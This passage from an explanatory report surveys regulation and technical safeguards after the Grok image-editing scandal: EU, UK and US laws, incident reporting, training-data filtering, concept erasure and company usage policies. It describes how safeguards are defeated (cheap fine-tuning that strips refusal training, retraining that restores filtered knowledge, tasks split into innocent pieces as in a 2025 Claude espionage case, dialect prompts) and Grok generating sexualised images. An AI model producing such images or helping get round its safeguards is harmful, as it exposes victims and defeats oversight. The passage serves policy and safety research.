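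Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined how X had done this and found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a possible risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle, 2026). One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The reports mainly discussed protecting minors by checking ages and controlling children's access to X, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

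Vergnolle rejects the possible defence that Grok is a separate service belonging to xAI. She argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system that X had to include. Her full study has not yet been published, so other lawyers have had little chance to test this argument. It seems strongest for the @Grok account, which published its pictures in X's own threads. X's omission resembles the one that Canada's privacy commissioner found at xAI, which never assessed @Grok separately.

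If X leaves Grok out of its report, that could also affect enforcement of the new ban. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the regulation makes the platform's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for judging the system. Without Grok in the report, the AI Office can still investigate on its own, but it would have to gather the evidence itself.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, and Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December that year. She asks whether Europe needed another law or needed to enforce the one it had. She has a good case that existing duties applied to @Grok. But the Digital Services Act's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms and search engines, so the Act could not have replaced the new ban in dealing with a small nudify site.

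### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it protected users from both. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

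According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. The investigation remains open. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X and order it to make changes, or ask a court to disrupt X's business in Britain.

The Online Safety Act, the law behind the case, treats a picture that @Grok posts on X as user content, just as if a person had made it. But Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Ofcom would have no power over a private conversation in which such a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

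Ofcom has also been updating its codes to recommend that some platforms use hash matching, including against the StopNCII database, to detect known intimate images. According to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*, Ofcom expected the codes to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved them. The change would help a woman when a deepfake of her keeps reappearing.

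### The duty to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act also requires suppliers of generators to make their output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty covers text, images, sound and video. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market. Suppliers can use methods such as C2PA records and invisible watermarks, which need only be as effective and robust as is technically feasible.

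The Act requires machine-readable marks, which help software recognise fakes, but exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. For example, a tool that brightens a photograph doesn't have to mark it, but one that changes the clothes of the person in it does. Separate rules require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and require people who publish deepfakes professionally to label them for viewers.

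More than 180 organisations had signed the Commission's voluntary code on marking and labelling by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies can choose other methods, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* warns that non-signatories may face closer scrutiny. The Commission doesn't treat marking as a substitute for the new ban. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said transparency about such images was "not nearly enough".

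### US laws on images and companion chatbots

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on supplying unsafe generators, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required sites and apps that host users' content to offer a way to report such images, remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Shultz and colleagues contrast the 48-hour limit with EU law, which sets no fixed deadline for removal.

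The duty would have applied to the nude images on X, but not to a model that shows a picture only to the user who asked for it. Like the EU ban, it covers only nudity or explicit sexual content, which excludes an ordinary bikini edit. The Act also depends on someone finding and reporting the picture. Platforms have a reason to remove images before checking them, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

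California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain something like a friendship or romance with the user. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which would give outsiders a count that companies rarely provide now.

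SB 243 lets injured users sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator's budget. But it addresses people who may harm themselves, and doesn't require companies to tell the police about a user who may harm somebody else, which was the issue at Tumbler Ridge.

### Monitoring and incident reports after release

The EU also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, whatever product the models are used in. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on incidents, and Meta refused to sign.

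Under that chapter, developers keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release. They can do so through user feedback, bounties for finding faults, analysis of logs that protects privacy, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. They also give independent evaluators free access to the model. When something goes seriously wrong, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

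- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because the deadlines are short, early reports will contain guesses, but the AI Office can learn of a fault while other developers still have time to check for it.

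California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All of these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will set a general reporting deadline of 72 hours.

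These laws define "incident" differently. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model if someone is hurt as a result. A shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight victims, would probably not qualify. Under the EU code, a single death can qualify if the developer establishes or suspects that its model helped cause it.

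Even the EU rule would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because nobody had yet been hurt. Incident reports go to a regulator rather than the police, and they describe how a model may have contributed to harm. In both Europe and California, the company still largely decides whether to tell the police about a user.

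## The critics' case and the replies to it

The new laws mostly let companies choose their own safeguards, and companies have relied heavily on filters, account checks and bans. Some critics object that these measures leave the model itself as dangerous as before. Others accept that the measures are useful but object to the power they give the companies.

### The dangerous ability stays in the model

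A model trained on much of the public internet learns virology. Training it to refuse questions about virology doesn't remove that knowledge, and neither does a filter, so anyone who gets past these safeguards can still use it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, which leaves developers and attackers in a "perpetual cat-and-mouse game".

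Rathi works at Anthropic, and the paper lists Anthropic's own classifiers among the defences that can be defeated with few resources. That claim is too broad for the newest version of the classifiers, in which testers found only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. A company that hosts its model can also repair a filter quickly and lift it for a researcher with a good reason.

These replies don't help with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can switch the filter off. Refusal training isn't much harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that existing methods of making a model resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training. Each step is a small adjustment to the weights based on a batch of examples, so an attacker can run hundreds of them with little compute.

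### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Software then searched every document in the training data and flagged those with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents. The looser version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it ran them through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

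The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. It tested them with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could get 46% right on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

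Next, the team simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose only protection was added in later training. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid that protection, but it didn't restore the missing biology knowledge to the filtered models.

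Discarding whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text, because a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise useful article. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving the rest of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens and ignored those tokens when updating the model's weights. In a stronger version, they also replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder.

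They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is its error in predicting medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

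One worry about filtering training data is that a model may need to understand a subject to know when to refuse. But when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the one that had never seen medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

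### What filtered training data cannot prevent

A model can still use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine, though they could also read the search results directly.

The team found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful subjects. Filtered models also trained this way resisted answering even when the prompt included the passage. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

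This weakness could be useful on a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a model with no dangerous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users. Controls outside the model would then determine who could reach that knowledge, and a user who tricked the model itself would get little of it.

Retraining is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a small obstacle, but they expect good training material to be a bigger one, since the biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Someone who intends to build real weapons might find suitable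 material even harder to assemble.

That obstacle disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which treat a protein's chain of amino acids much like a sentence and can predict how a mutation will affect the protein. They removed all viral proteins from the training data. In their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed for others.

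Most of that loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. Training on the removed sequences, which come from a public database, then restored the model's ability to predict viral sequences at a cost of $47 to $79. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this extra training took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train the original model.

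Filtering also does little about harms that need no specialist knowledge, such as harassment or fake bank warnings. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime.

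Filtering is therefore the best protection so far for an open-weight model that would otherwise learn dangerous science. It will stop people who use the model unmodified, but it is weak against anyone with the right data and some skill. It also removes too much for a general product, because a model without medical knowledge is useless to a nurse. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer approach that confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part for public release and keep a complete version for trusted users.

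### Erasing a concept from an image model

Developers can also try to make a finished image model forget how to draw something. A diffusion model estimates the noise in a picture, and the prompt changes that estimate. If ε(x) is the model's estimate for picture x without a prompt and ε(x, c) is its estimate with the prompt c, the difference between them is what the prompt contributes. One way to erase a concept is to train a copy of the model whose estimate for that prompt is close to

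ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength of the effect. If c is "nudity", the new model steers away from nudity when the user asks for it.

This changes the weights, so users can't remove it as easily as Stable Diffusion's separate safety checker. But it modifies a model that has already learned the concept, and the same strategy has not been robust in language models. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, hiding the medical tokens from the start took 13 times as much retraining to undo as a leading method of unlearning medicine. Small add-on files like those people share on Civitai could probably reteach an image model an erased concept.

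Erasure is even less suited to edits of uploaded photographs. Removing a celebrity's name from a model may stop people from asking for her by name, but a user who uploads a picture of a colleague supplies her face directly. The model also needs to be able to draw underwear for a clothing catalogue. Neither erasure nor filtered training data would let it distinguish a catalogue request from a request to undress the colleague, so the company has to look for other evidence of abuse.

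### What a model cannot know

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general argument from this kind of problem. *AI safety is not a model property*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, compares making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with all the harm in the attachment or the linked page. A model that writes the email has no access to either, so it could reliably refuse phishing only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

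Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They consider AI-generated child sexual abuse material wrong however it is used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce it. They first listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person depicted consented. A developer can only train the model to refuse all intimate imagery, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would not be.

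The argument shows that some protection has to lie outside the model, but it gives little support to the filters that companies put there. A filter on replies processes the same innocent email as the model and has no more information about the attachment. Measures that bring in new evidence do better. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reviewing whole accounts, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and compare them with an attack that has happened. They also want defences where the harm occurs, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They acknowledge that this shifts much of the burden to the rest of society.

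Parts of the essay are out of date. In 2024, models mostly wrote text for people to use. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends out both has much of the context that the essay assumes models lack. Attackers can hide that context by dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces, as the hackers who used Claude for espionage did in 2025, so the argument still holds in a weaker form. The essay's view that open models add little risk in finding software flaws looks harder to defend now that GLM 5.3 can write working attacks on Firefox.

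A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of the essay's points but objects to ruling out any level in advance. It recommends choosing the best place for each protection, whether in the model, the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. The experiments with training data support this view, because leaving out dangerous biology doesn't require knowing what any user intends, though it also leaves honest researchers without the model's help on that subject.

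### Rules that companies write and judge themselves

Filters and bans, however well they work, give a company power over its users. Klyman objects that developers write their usage policies without input from users or outside partners, and largely to reduce legal, political and reputational risks to themselves. Large customers may negotiate better terms, but individuals can't. These companies decide what hundreds of millions of people may write or draw with AI, though no democratic process gave them that job.

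Companies also have reason not to search thoroughly for problems in their models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that tests how well its model can run a complete hacking operation may discover a danger it can't fix. The developer would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that helps hackers.

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two disclose nothing about the risks of their models or what they do to reduce them.

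Five of the indicators cover usage policies, including who may use a model and for what, how the company enforces the rules and how often, and how the rules vary by region. The previous edition covered appeals instead of the frequency of enforcement. Klyman reports that in 2024, ten of 14 companies gave at least some general details about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy.

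The average fell partly because the 2025 edition is harder, with many new questions, and covers some companies for the first time. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. A high score shows only that a company has described what it does, not how well it enforces its rules.

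Companies can reply that someone has to decide within seconds whether to block a request, using evidence that only the company holds. That is a good reason to let companies apply the rules, but a poor reason to let them alone judge the results. A court or regulator can't review every blocked reply, but it could require companies to publish their error rates and let an independent body hear appeals against bans. OpenAI's figures for Sora 2, which include the share of harmless material that its filters block, show that a company can publish such numbers without giving attackers instructions.

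### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Independent researchers could check companies' claims more easily if testing didn't put their accounts at risk. To test whether a safeguard works, they often have to request something the usage policy forbids. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith testers from legal action. Klyman adds that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

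The idea has since become one of the standards for measuring companies. The index now includes an indicator on whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, and others on rewards for finding faults and how to report them. As worded, the legal-action indicator measures disclosure, so a company might earn the point without promising much. A promise not to sue would also do little for someone who lost their account halfway through a study. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice have gone further by agreeing to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models.

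Even a legal right to data can fail if a company ignores it. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for data to help it find accounts that promoted nudify apps. The Digital Services Act entitles qualifying researchers to data for studying such risks, but X refused in the same words it had used to reject many other requests, and didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Apple's and Google's app stores gave access fairly readily, while Meta attached burdensome conditions.

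At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The scandal over Grok's image editing followed within weeks. AlgorithmWatch was studying apps that other people advertised on X. Its research might not have revealed the fault in Grok, but it would have shown outsiders earlier how X handled sexualised images. Marsh reports that X found no violation in a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

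Companies can fairly object to a broad safe harbour because criminals can pose as researchers, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage case posed as security staff. Vetting applicants reduces this risk, but a company that does the vetting chooses its own critics. An outside body, such as a university or a public institute, could approve researchers instead.

### Lawful speech, languages and groups

Usage policies ban much that the law allows, and Klyman gives examples of useful work they can obstruct. Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbade uses related to operating heavy machinery that could injure people, which could plausibly cover a robotics company that turns spoken instructions into commands. Bans on sexual content can stop sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, even though doing so might spare them some harassment. Bans on content about illegal drugs can hinder charities that help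 make drug use safer.

Governments can also influence companies' usage policies. Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users from generating content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, wording that Klyman traces to Chinese government requirements. A user who breaks such a rule may take the refusal for an ordinary company decision.

Developers can answer that they are not governments, and that a person refused by one can try another. This reply holds where policies differ, as they do on political campaigning. It is weaker where all the large services ban the same thing, though people can still turn to open-weight models. Some developers have also asked the public for its views. In one project, researchers surveyed Americans on how a language model should behave and used their answers to train an Anthropic model. Klyman thinks such exercises are still not enough to make the companies'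 power legitimate, and a survey of Americans doesn't represent users elsewhere.

Even a rule that everyone accepts can affect people unequally when software applies it. Neumann and colleagues note that language models moderate content less well in languages other than English, so speakers of those languages may face more wrongful blocks and get less protection from real abuse. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Klyman cites research in which prompts in uncommon dialects got models to break their developers' rules despite the filters. Filters have also mistaken reclaimed slurs in English for hatred. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images is far more likely to miss those that show Black children.

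Safeguards built into the model have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues write that training data is hard to filter partly because the internet has many languages and moderation has cultural biases. Mistakes in that filtering are also harder to correct, because a company can adjust a released model's filter in a day but may have to train a new model to restore knowledge it left out. The best remedy in either case is to test on more languages and groups and publish the results, as OpenAI did for its abuse classifier.

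### The people who look at the material

Automatic checks handle most content, but people still label the examples that train them and review the hardest cases. These workers may spend much of the day reading threats or looking at pictures of abused children. Neumann and colleagues cite *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, a report on moderators and data labellers by the group Equidem. Klyman wrote in 2024 that companies were cutting the teams that enforce their rules while rushing to release models, which could leave fewer people to share this work.

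Supporters of automation reply that better software can spare people from viewing some of this material. Hash matching recognises a known abuse image without anyone looking at it again, and Anthropic trains its weapons classifiers largely on text written by a model. But a more accurate filter mostly removes harmless items from a reviewer's queue. If OpenAI's new classifier for abuse images works as the company expects, reviewers will see fewer images in total but about as many images of abused children.

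Companies disclose little about the workers who review users' accounts. One of the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index covers the pay, location and legal protections of people who produce training data, but none covers the reviewers' working conditions. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how long reviewers spend on such material or what help they get.

Some other reforms critics want would add to this work. Neumann and colleagues want people to be able to appeal, because software can't take responsibility for a mistake. But if a user appeals against a ban for uploading an abusive image, someone has to look at the image again.
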